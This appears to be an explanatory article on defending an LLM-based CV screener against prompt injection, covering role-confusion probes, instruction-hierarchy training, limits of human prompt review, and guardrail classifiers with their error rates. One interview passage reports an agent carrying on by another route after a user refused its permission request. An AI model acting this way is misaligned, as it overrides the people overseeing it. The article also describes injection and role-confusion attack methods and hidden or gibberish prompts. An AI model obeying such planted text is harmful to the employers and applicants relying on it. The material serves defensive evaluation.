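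The scores help predict behaviour. Ye and colleagues asked an agent (a model that can run commands on a computer) to summarise a web page containing an instruction to upload a file of passwords. They ran 1,000 trials with gpt-oss-20b, keeping the instruction the same and varying only the text around it. The agent obeyed in 2% of the trials where the instruction scored lowest as user text, and in 70% of those where it scored highest. The probe's score is available before the model writes any tokens, so it might one day support a warning system.

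Ye and colleagues conclude that the confusion causes the obedience. This is plausible, but they varied the text without altering the activations directly, so the surrounding text could have affected the score and the behaviour separately. Gpt-oss-20b is also unusually easy to mislead. In a smaller test with ordinary injections, it complied 26% of the time, while the other models complied 0% to 2% of the time. The range from 2% to 70% may therefore not hold for stronger models.

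The probe results may also explain why long system prompts tend to lose their priority over the user's instructions. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the prompt scored almost 100% as system text even without tags, and the score fell steadily with distance from the start. When the researchers placed a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens into a conversation, it scored only about 5%. If other models behave like this, a rule at the end of the recruiter's long set of standing instructions may influence the model less than one at the beginning. But Ye and colleagues tested only this model, and they note that developers train models on system prompts in very different ways.

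They also took 160 prompts from *Control Illusion* in which the system and user messages conflict, and used the balance between system and user scores to predict which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow. Given one prompt where the model followed the user's instruction and one where it didn't, this method correctly identified which was which 74% of the time, compared with 59% using prompt length alone and 50% expected from guessing.

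The four models in the study are open and have 20 to 120 billion parameters, so nobody has shown that the largest commercial models work the same way. A linear probe can find only information that is laid out in a simple way. The most striking results come from gpt-oss-20b, the model that suits the method best. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a plainer account of the same research, adds that this model separates all the roles especially well and that the reasoning is often harder to pick out in other models.

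### Training models to rank their sources

If the tags have too little influence, developers can try to strengthen it through training. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes models to give some kinds of message priority over others. StruQ (Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to follow only the instructions inside blocks marked off by special tokens. Its successor, SecAlign, uses preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

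*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model's design instead. A model normally converts a token into the same list of numbers, called an embedding, wherever the token appears. ASIDE uses one embedding for a token in an instruction and another, which starts out as a rotated copy, for the same token in data. Every word of the CV would then carry a mark of its source, instead of depending on a tag that may be thousands of tokens away. This should make the model much less likely to lose track of the source, but as with role tags, the effect still depends on training.

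Training of this kind can work well on the separation test. In their earlier study, Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models with preference optimisation, which raised the average separation score from 37.5% to about 96%. But the models also answered fewer of the questions placed among their instructions, which they should have answered. The average share answered fell from 68% to 50%, and Llama-2's fell from 83% to 17%. A recruiter using such a model might find that it resisted commands in CVs but also skipped some of the recruiter's own.

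The large developers have since made their models harder to attack. In tests by Ye and colleagues, o4-mini, the GPT-5 family and gpt-oss-120b resisted at least 98% of ordinary injections. But an attack that the researchers designed to exploit role confusion succeeded against the same models in 56% to 70% of attempts. The researchers say that the leading closed models can now mostly resist this attack.

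Their later account also cites a May 2026 study in which a set of automated attacks succeeded in 11% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% against GPT-5.4. These figures show that well-resourced training had not solved the problem by the spring of 2026. They don't show that models got worse after the earlier tests, because success rates depend heavily on the attacks used. Both models' developers have since released newer models, and the rates for those on sale in December 2026 may be lower.

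### Sources or familiar attacks

A model can resist an injection by treating text from a tool as information, whatever it contains, or by recognising the wording of a known attack. Ye and colleagues argue that current models mostly recognise the wording. If they are right, a good score on published attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

Part of their evidence is that models with nearly perfect scores on fixed sets of attacks often fail against people who keep adjusting their attacks. They also cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, *Defenses against prompt attacks learn surface heuristics*, which found that models detect injections through shallow cues such as particular words. Even when closed models resist the role-confusion attack, they seem to rely on style, rejecting text that doesn't sound like their own reasoning.

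Ye and colleagues also explain why recognising attacks is a poor substitute for identifying the source of an instruction. A model that learns to treat every request to upload a file as suspect will sometimes refuse its own user. Similarly, a model that learned to treat "approve this candidate for interview" as suspect would become less useful to the recruiter.

The separation tests are evidence on the other side. Their questions, such as the one about crows, aren't attacks, and Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a separate training set. When the fine-tuned models answered a question among the instructions, they usually didn't answer the same question in the data. Memorised attacks can't explain this, so the training must have taught the models something about where text appears.

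The models may still have learned a cruder cue than where the text came from. The test questions are unrelated to the text around them, so a model could do fairly well by ignoring any sentence that seems out of place. Such a model would also skip some of the stray questions among its instructions, as the tested models did. The separation score would partly hide this, because it leaves out all cases where the model didn't answer the question among the instructions.

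Both explanations are probably partly right. The tags have a measurable effect inside all four models that Ye and colleagues probed, so training can build on that. But the effect was weak compared with that of style, and the failures against unfamiliar attacks suggest that much of the models' resistance comes from recognising known wording. Outsiders can't inspect the activations of the closed models that most companies use, so they have to judge those models from their behaviour.

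A buyer can run a simple version of the separation test without using an attack. The recruiter normally asks for scores out of 10. In one set of trials, the recruiter's request also contains the sentence "Give the score out of 20", and in another set the sentence is in the CV instead. The sentence is harmless, fits the task, and doesn't resemble a known injection. A model that tracks the source will change the scale only when the recruiter asks. If it also changes the scale when the sentence is in the CV, an applicant can give it instructions.

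## Having a person review the prompt

Moving a sentence about the scoring scale tests only one behaviour. To cover the rest, the employer might ask someone to read the whole prompt and approve it. The reviewer has to predict from the text what the model will do. In the recruiter's case, this means reading the standing instructions p and predicting the model's replies to p followed by any CV x that an applicant might send.

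People find this kind of prediction difficult. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had 28 people predict how GPT-4, a model from 2023, would answer follow-up questions. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When they could also read the model's explanations, their accuracy rose to only 63%, but their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

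In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people wrote a system prompt for a chatbot and estimated how strongly the chatbot would show traits such as empathy and sycophancy. They misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 246 people received a ready-made system prompt and made similar estimates before and after a ten-minute chat. Participants who also saw a chart of the traits, computed from the model's activations, made somewhat better estimates and were less overconfident. Both studies treated the activations as the correct answer and both were about personality, so they don't give an error rate for someone reviewing a recruitment prompt, but they suggest that the text alone leaves out information a reviewer could use.

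### Reading time

Most system prompts are short enough to read. In *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, Copes counted the words in the prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude chatbot. Claude Haiku 3's prompt had 114 words in July 2024, and Claude Opus 5's had about 3,200 two years later. A prompt from November 2024 was even longer, partly because it contained separate instructions for chats with and without images. The instructions for agents in *AGENTIF* (2025), a test based on real applications, average 1,723 words. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) examined the system prompts of three coding agents, which ranged from 245 lines to 1,490 for Anthropic's Claude Code.

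A model can receive far more text than this. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window (the most text the model can handle at once) of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. A token is usually estimated at three-quarters of an English word, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words. A person reading silently at an ordinary speed of 238 words a minute would need about 52 hours to read them.

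| Text | Approximate length | Time to read once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 system prompt, 2024 | 114 words | 30 seconds |
| Average instructions in *AGENTIF* | 1,723 words | 7 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 system prompt, 2026 | 3,200 words | 13 minutes |
| Claude Code system prompt, early 2026 | 78,000 characters, or 13,000 words | 55 minutes |
| Largest input to GPT-6 Astra | 690,000 words | 48 hours |

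### Pairs of instructions

A reviewer also has to consider how the instructions affect each other. The number of pairs among n instructions is

$$\binom{n}{2}=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

so 500 instructions make 124,750 pairs that might conflict. At one minute per pair, checking them would take 52 forty-hour weeks.

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested all 231 pairs from a set of 22 instructions. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible, such as a maximum of 50 words with a minimum of 150, and a careful reader would probably catch those. But about 12% of the other 216 pairs also failed much more often than the separate instructions would predict. (The paper's 95% interval runs from 4.6% to 11.6%, so the true share may be lower.) For example, a reviewer would have little reason to suspect a prompt that asks for exactly five bullet points and a section headed "Assumptions",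 because a reply can contain both, but the tested model never managed it.

Anand and Chattaraj also combined up to 20 of the instructions at random. When three models received one instruction at a time, they followed about 96% of them. With 20 at once, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. The scores with 20 instructions exaggerate the problem for a sensibly written prompt, because a random 20 of the 22 instructions will contain about 12 of the 15 impossible pairs on average, so no model could have scored close to 100%.

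To study how the number of instructions alone affects a model, researchers need instructions that don't conflict. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test that asks for a business report containing up to 500 given words. With all 500, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a survey of this research, describes three patterns in the results. As the number of words grew, GPT-4o's accuracy fell exponentially and GPT-4.1's fell linearly, but the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a certain number and then got worse quickly. The last pattern makes a reviewer's job harder, because a prompt that has always worked might be a few rules away from failing.

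Newer models do much better on this test, and losing track of a long list is no longer the main worry with the best ones. When the software company Arize repeated the test in May 2026, current models included every word in a list of 500. According to Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, with 5,000 words GPT-5.5 still included 99%, apart from one dip, while Claude Opus 4.7 included about half. Arize sells tools for testing AI systems, but it roughly reproduced the 2025 results on three older models, which makes the improvement easier to believe.

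Including a word is a very simple instruction, though, and including one word rarely makes it harder to include another. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. Kutomanov reports that by 80 rules, practically every reply from each model broke at least one, however the researchers laid out the rules. The models may still have followed most of them. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all 80 in fewer than 2% of replies. At 99% per rule, the figure is 45%.

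Arize also found that Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes refused the whole task because certain combinations of words triggered one of Anthropic's safety classifiers. This happened more often as the list grew, even when the added words were deliberately innocuous. A reviewer would not have predicted the refusals by reading the list and approving each word separately.

### Text that arrives at run time

Software often assembles the full prompt only when someone uses the model. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that Claude Code combines its system prompt with project files, saved memories, optional sets of instructions called skills, and other sources. When Anthropic's staff read records of their own use, they found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The conflicts were between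 the system prompt, the skills and the users' requests, so someone who reviewed only one of these could not have seen them.

Even the developer's part of the prompt can vary. Google's Gemini CLI, another agent Mason studied, builds its system prompt from separate pieces of code, and settings determine which pieces it includes. Ten independent on-off settings would allow 1,024 different prompts. To get a version to read, Mason had to write a program that assembled one with as many features as possible switched on.

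Published prompts can be incomplete too. Willison (2026) noticed in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool for ending conversations, but the model could still describe detailed rules for using it. The model attributed these rules to extra text that varies with the features in use. Copes adds that Anthropic can insert a reminder during a conversation when a safety check detects a risk or the conversation gets very long.

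For the recruiter, the CV is the most important text that arrives at run time, because a stranger wrote it. A person would need about 28 hours to read 500 CVs of 800 words each before the model does, and someone who read them all that carefully could also score them.

Even if a reviewer could see all the text in advance, they would have to allow for system prompts losing influence as a conversation goes on. In SEQUOR, a test of 50-turn conversations that Kutomanov summarises, accuracy fell between the first turn and the last by more than 11% on a single requirement and by more than 38% with several requirements at once.

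### Hidden, unreadable and unstated instructions

Some characters reach the model without appearing on the screen. Von Hippel and Miyazono cite a case in which hidden characters in configuration files led AI coding tools to generate malicious code. A program can find these characters even though a person can't see them. A fixed English prompt can also be restricted to a strict character set without losing anything.

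Other text is visible but means nothing to a human reader. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed and McCabe, 2023) found that many ordinary prompts have an unintelligible counterpart that makes a model behave in a similar way. These "evil twins" also worked on models other than the one used to find them. Other early studies, summarised in *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), found that machine-generated prompts often activate different pathways inside a model from natural text, even when the output is similar. These models are old, and the results don't show how common such prompts are today, but they do show that gibberish isn't necessarily harmless. The practical rule for a reviewer is to refuse any passage that nobody can explain.

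A reviewer who understands a prompt may still be wrong about its effect, because readable text can also have effects that its meaning doesn't suggest. *What's the Difference?* (2025) cites a 2024 study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the prompt made results unstable, and another from that year in which extra spaces could change a model's answers to questions about opinions. Newer models are steadier, but not completely. Kutomanov describes a separate test by Dong and colleagues that credits a model with a task only if it succeeds on several close variants, such as paraphrases or versions with a distracting addition. Compared with ordinary scoring, this lowered models' results by between 18% (GPT-5) and 62%.

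The recruiter's instructions might also leave things out, such as how to treat career breaks or foreign qualifications, and the model then has to handle these by default. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models met unstated requirements in 41% of cases. But prompts that left requirements out were twice as likely to get worse results after a change to the model or the prompt, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. The paper also found that writing down every requirement didn't consistently help, because the models could follow only so many instructions and the requirements could conflict. A reviewer who finds an omission therefore can't assume that adding a sentence will improve the prompt.

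### Attention

Coding agents often ask a person for permission before they run a command, so they provide some of the clearest figures on reviewers' attention. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's 2026 announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless. But the website Hyrax reports that when Anthropic tested people with 1,053 dangerous commands, they blocked only 143, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands and did not get worse as the session went on.

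Anthropic published these results when it made the classifier the default for most customers, and the comparison between people and the classifier depends on which commands Anthropic chose. That choice does not explain the decline during a session as easily, and the decline is more worrying for anyone who plans to have a person search hundreds of harmless CVs for a rare attack.

Many approval requests also contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A command to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Some products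 show only "Allow this action?", which leaves users essentially guessing, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

Refusing a request doesn't always solve the problem either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, and the agent then carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit.

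People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual requests. It concludes that developers read plans carefully and approve the requests with little attention, although plans may also give them more to disagree with. Reviewing a prompt once before launch is more like judging a plan, while approving every small edit to it for two years is more like approving individual requests, so the reviewer's attention may decline in the same way.

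### Aids to review

Software can reduce a reviewer's work. The simplest aid is version comparison, which shows exactly which words someone has added or removed. Willison keeps Anthropic's published prompts in a public repository for this purpose. Comparing the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 showed that Anthropic had added a long section on song lyrics and dropped a rule about warning abusive users before ending a conversation. Someone who read only the new prompt could not have noticed the deletion.

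But the same prompt can have a different effect on a new model. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) compares two versions of an instruction about web searches. The old version specified one search for a single fact and five to ten for deeper research, while the new one asks only for as many as the answer needs. Breunig suspects that newer models had followed the numbers too literally. A reviewer of Fable 5 also found that an existing set of instructions for making slides produced terrible results until he deleted many of them. If a supplier replaces the model but keeps the prompt, a comparison of the prompts will show no changes, even though the old approval may no longer hold.

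Automated checks can find some of the conflicts. Mason divided Claude Code's system prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each by subject and by whether it required or prohibited something. Checking every pair of blocks against five rules would have taken about 15,680 evaluations, but skipping unrelated pairs reduced this to between 100 and 200. He found 21 problems, including four direct contradictions. One part of the prompt told the model always to use a task-list tool, while the instructions for saving code told it never to do so. Mason judged that a program could have found 20 of the 21 problems without a language model, once someone had labelled the blocks. He didn't measure how often the contradictions changed what the agent did. *Agents as Software* (2026) proposes broader checks, such as whether a prompt specifies which instructions to trust and when to ask for clarification, but reports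 no results for them.

Mason also asked ten models to read the prompts and note anything interesting. They produced 152 findings for $0.27, not counting one model that he used through a subscription. One finding matched a bug that Google later partly fixed. But in a correction from October 2026, Mason acknowledged that nobody had recorded a human verdict on each finding, so the share of false alarms is unknown. These results show that models can cheaply suggest places to look, but not that their list is complete or mostly right.

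The models in *ConInstruct* could identify most contradictions when asked in a separate request, so Mason goes too far in arguing that a model that resolves conflicts while carrying out a prompt can't also be the one that detects them. Using a different model is still a sensible precaution. Willison has an OpenAI model summarise the changes to Claude's prompts, because text from those prompts might influence Claude's summary.

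A shorter prompt makes every other part of the review easier. Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models and found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This is good evidence that many of the rules were no longer necessary for ordinary coding, but weaker evidence about rules for rare emergencies, which such evaluations might never test. Anthropic also moved some instructions into skills that the model loads when it needs them. Each file is easier to review, but the reviewer again doesn't know which combination the model will receive. Mason found that the worst problems in Gemini CLI's modular prompt were at the joins between modules that worked well separately.

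Reorganising a prompt can help as well. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite long lists of instructions, grouping related ones and stating which take priority in a conflict. For prompts with 8 to 20 instructions, the share of instructions followed rose by 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no clear difference for Claude Sonnet itself. Anand and Chattaraj did not test whether human reviewers made better predictions from the rewritten version.

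Behavioural tests are the most useful aid because they let the reviewer observe some of what they would otherwise have to predict. The employer runs the prompt on a set of CVs and counts how often the model follows each instruction. A program should do the counting wherever possible. Harada and colleagues, whose work Kutomanov summarises, gave models ten instructions at once and checked whether each reply followed all of them. A model acting as judge passed 66% of the replies, while a program passed 21%. The employer also has to repeat the tests after every change to the model or the prompt, and the tests cover only the kinds of CV that somebody thought to include.

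### Certifying a short prompt

Suppose the recruiter has 12 standing instructions, totalling 400 words. A reviewer can read them in less than two minutes and, at a minute per pair, compare all 66 pairs in just over an hour. With a few simple programs, the reviewer can reasonably certify that this is the exact text in use, that it contains no hidden characters, and that no two instructions plainly contradict each other. The reviewer can also identify who can change the text and where the software inserts the CV.

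A claim about the model's behaviour needs test results that show how often a named version followed each instruction, on which CVs, and with what settings. The approval should lapse when the supplier changes the model or anyone edits the prompt. It can't cover applicants' CVs, because they arrive after the reviewer has signed.

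## Choosing a filter and working out its errors

Nobody can approve CVs in advance, so many companies add a guardrail filter that checks each input as it arrives. Every filter lets some attacks through and blocks some honest applicants. A buyer needs to estimate both error rates, which depend partly on how the filter classifies inputs.

### Phrase lists and trained classifiers

The simplest filter searches the text for banned phrases. It takes almost no time, and anyone can check its results. It is also a recognizer in LangSec's sense, because it decides exactly whether a text contains a listed phrase. But, as with the security engineer's CV, a text that contains a listed phrase isn't necessarily an attack. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared keyword search with single neurons selected from open models. The neurons generally detected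 harmful text better than the keywords, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Most commercial filters are classifiers of this trained kind. A developer often starts with a small model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018 for analysing text instead of writing it, and trains it on examples labelled harmful or harmless. For an input x, the classifier calculates a score B(x) between 0 and 1, and the software compares the score with a threshold τ:

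$$\mathrm{verdict}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{pass} & \text{if } B(x)\le \tau\\ \text{block} & \text{if } B(x)>\tau\end{cases}$$

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) reports that two lightweight classifiers took 0.04 to 0.08 seconds per input in tests. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails. Classifiers tend to misjudge harmless text about alarming subjects, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, and attacks unlike those in their training data.

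### Language models as judges

An operator can also give an LLM a written policy and the input, and ask whether the input breaks the policy. This kind of judge can consider context, so it is more likely to recognise that the engineer is only quoting an attack. The operator can also change the policy without training anything. But a judge adds delay and cost. The judges that Kuamr and colleagues tested took between 0.4 and 8.9 seconds, and the slowest were those told to reason step by step. A judge as capable as the main model could double the cost of every request.

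A judge's error rates depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tried four wordings on prompt injections hidden in documents and other outside data, and the detection rate ranged from 11% to 93%. The wording that reached 93% told the judge to act as a security analyst, and it also flagged 91% of one set of harmless emails. A judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so each wording has one fixed pair of error rates. The judge is also an LLM that reads the CV, so an instruction in the CV might influence its verdict.

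*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way Anthropic has found to do this with less computation. After each of Claude's replies, the software adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude has just processed the whole conversation and the results are still in memory, so the assessment requires only a few extra tokens. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both missed. Because the assessment comes after the reply, it is more useful for finding people who misuse a model than for keeping a bad CV away from it.

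### Activation probes

The fourth kind of filter reads the main model's activations, as the role probes did. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest version gives each token a score and averages the scores over the whole prompt:

$$f(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

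Here n is the number of tokens, $x_j$ holds the activations for token j, and w is a list of weights learned from labelled prompts. The main model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Google's best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

A probe's score can also determine which prompts get a more expensive check. In a cascade, the software allows a prompt if the score is low, blocks it if the score is high, and sends it to an LLM if the score is in between. When Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error rate than the probe or the LLM alone. The error bars overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but a cascade can clearly match the LLM at a small fraction of its cost.

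A recruiter who rents a closed model must either rely on the supplier to run the probe or, as Fomin suggests, run a small open model alongside it just to classify the CVs.

### Long inputs

BERT can read at most 512 tokens, or about 380 words, at once. To check an 800-word CV, the software has to cut it into three pieces, score each one, and block the CV if any score is above the threshold. Software that discards everything after the limit leaves that text unchecked.

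Splitting the text can change its apparent meaning. Suppose the second piece of the engineer's CV ends with "I reported a chatbot that obeyed the following words", and the third piece begins with the words themselves. The classifier reads the third piece as a bare command. It can also miss a passage that is objectionable only when combined with something on an earlier page. Overlapping the pieces helps when a cut falls in the middle of a sentence, but not when the related passages are far apart.

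Each piece is also another chance of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags a share f of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless documents with k pieces that it flags is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

With f at 1%, this is about 3% for the three-piece CV and 63% for a document of 100 pieces.

A probe can process the whole prompt, but combining its scores for each token creates a similar problem. Kramár and colleagues hid harmful requests in very long prompts full of ordinary code. A probe that averaged the scores missed 99% of the requests, because the harmless tokens outweighed the harmful ones. A version that used the highest-scoring tokens missed none, but it flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The researchers chose a probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% and flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts. Ten tokens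 would be far too little context for a text classifier, but each token's activations also reflect the text before it.

The same probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. Each message in such an attack might look acceptable on its own, with the harmful purpose clear only from the whole exchange.

### Resemblance to labelled examples

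A date checker tests whether an input belongs to a specified set. A trained classifier estimates how likely the input is to be harmful, judging by the labelled examples it resembles:

$$B(x)\approx P(\text{harmful}\mid x)\quad\text{in the training data}$$

Classifiers trained on the same examples can perform very differently on new inputs. Fomin trained a probe on each of several open models, using the same labelled prompts, and then tested the probes on a set of injections that were not in the training data. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the injections, and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

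Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, shows that the usual method of testing hides this problem. Researchers normally collect several datasets, train on part of each, and test on the rest. Fomin compared this with leaving one dataset out of training and testing on it. The study used 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts and measured AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 on the datasets left out.

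The difference was larger for some kinds of text. The probe wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary business emails from Enron as malicious when its training had included other Enron emails, and about 17% when it hadn't. A recruiter may have a similar problem if the supplier has never trained the filter on CVs.

A classifier can do well in the usual test by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. Each dataset has its own format, and most contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so the format often reveals the label. Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset from the model's internal features, and it was right 96.6% of the time. This shortcut probably explains part of the gap, but removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets barely changed the AUC, and seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that those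 14 features cause the gap.

### One attack in a thousand

Suppose the recruiter receives 10,000 CVs, and 10 of them contain injections. The filter has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 9.5 of the 10 attacks on average, but it also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless CVs, which is about 100. Write d for the detection rate, f for the false positive rate and π for the share of CVs that contain an attack. The share of alarms that are real is

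$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}=\frac{9.5}{9.5+99.9}\approx 8.7\%$$

More than nine in ten alarms are therefore false, even though the filter's error rates sound low. A supplier could truthfully describe this filter as 99% accurate, but a filter that never blocked anything would be 99.9% accurate on the same CVs.

Whether 100 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens to the flagged CVs. If the software rejects them all, about 100 honest applicants lose their chance of an interview. If a person reads them instead, that takes about six hours at ordinary reading speed, compared with 560 hours for all 10,000 CVs. But most of the flagged CVs will have nothing wrong with them, so the reader's attention may decline, as it did among the people approving commands.

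The score can also be misleading. Developers often train classifiers on roughly equal numbers of malicious and harmless examples, and 47% of the prompts in Fomin's collection were malicious. Suppose a classifier trained on an equal mixture gives a CV a score of 0.9. If the score is accurate for that mixture, the odds of an attack are 9 to 1. But in the recruiter's pile, harmless CVs outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, so the same score means odds of 9 to 999, a probability below 1%.

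### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold makes the filter block less, so it produces fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. The table shows the results of running an imaginary filter at three settings on the same 10,000 CVs.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Attacks caught, of 10 | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 9.9 | 500 | 2% |
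| Middle | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 6 | 10 | 38% |

The choice depends on how much worse it is to miss an attack than to block an honest applicant. Kramár and colleagues weighted errors on ordinary harmless prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are very rare in Gemini's traffic and Google wanted almost never to block ordinary users. They gave wrongly blocking a harmless question about cybersecurity less than half the weight of missing an attack. A recruiter who sends flagged applications to a person could reasonably give false alarms much less weight.

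When the threshold rises, the share of attacks caught can fall further for real detectors than for the imaginary one. In *Beyond AUROC*, a university study, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals. They ran the detectors on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, against 12 families of published jailbreaks. With a target false positive rate of 5%, the best combination of detector and model caught an average of 74% of attacks across the families. At 1%, no combination averaged more than 42%. If a filter did equally well on injections in CVs, it would catch about four of the recruiter's ten and still raise 100 false alarms.

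The change for a single family of attacks can be much larger than the average. On Llama-2, one detector caught 11% of the attacks in one family when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts. With a slightly lower threshold, it flagged 7.6% of harmless prompts and caught every attack in the family. The detector had scored these attacks above most harmless prompts, but most of their scores were just below the first threshold. A high AUC is therefore a poor guide to how many attacks a filter will block at the false-positive rate an operator can accept.

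### Setting the threshold on real inputs

To set a threshold for a false positive rate α, a developer collects harmless examples C, calculates their scores, and chooses the value that only a share α of them exceed:

$$\tau_\alpha=Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{B(x):x\in C\}\big)$$

where Q is the quantile. The resulting rate applies to inputs like those in C. Tehabsim and colleagues set a detector called MTK to 5% using a tidy collection of written instructions. On messages from real chatbot users, the same threshold flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts, depending on the model.

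They then reset the threshold using real users' messages. The false positive rate returned to about 5%, but on Llama-2 the average detection rate fell from 97% to 57%. Much of the original detection rate had depended on a threshold that also blocked far too many honest users. A supplier who reports detection rates on attacks and false positive rates on tidy examples could unintentionally mislead readers in the same way.

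An employer can measure the false positive rate on CVs it has already received. If the filter flags 10 of 1,000 harmless CVs, the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%, provided that new applicants resemble past ones. Counting false alarms separately for different groups of applicants also makes sense. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) warn that detectors based on activations may inherit biases and flag some styles of writing more than others. A recruiter could then unfairly reject people who learned the language as adults.

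Measuring the detection rate is harder, because an employer may have few real attacks to test with. Adding examples of an attack that a filter misses can also make the filter worse at catching other attacks. MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 stored examples. On Llama-3, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious examples with ones resembling an attack that MTK had almost always missed. Its detection rate for that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but its average for the other 11 attack families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same replacement cut the average for the other families from 47% to 10% and didn't improve detection of the intended attack. A filter therefore needs full retesting after each update, even one that only adds examples.

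### Published comparisons

Kumar and colleagues compared ten guardrail products and open classifiers, and four LLMs used as judges, on sets of harmless and harmful prompts. The table gives F1 scores for some of them. The first two columns of scores are for harmless prompts, and the next three are for attacks. A low score on harmless prompts means the filter blocked too many of them.

| Filter | Harmless but alarming | Harmless role-play | Jailbreaks | Long jailbreaks | Prompt injections | Delay |
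|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 100% | 99.5% | 16.2% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 0.07 s |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 93.8% | 11.2% | 78.5% | 81.9% | 85.4% | 0.2 s |
| Enkrypt AI's own product | 92.0% | 99.3% | 84.3% | 100% | 94.1% | 0.05 s |
| Llama Guard | 97.1% | 97.2% | 63.6% | 49.4% | 86.8% | 1–1.5 s |
| GPT-4o, short policy | 97.5% | 99.5% | 81.9% | 46.3% | 84.8% | 1 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with reasoning | 85.7% | 97.2% | 89.5% | 76.9% | 96.0% | 8–9 s |

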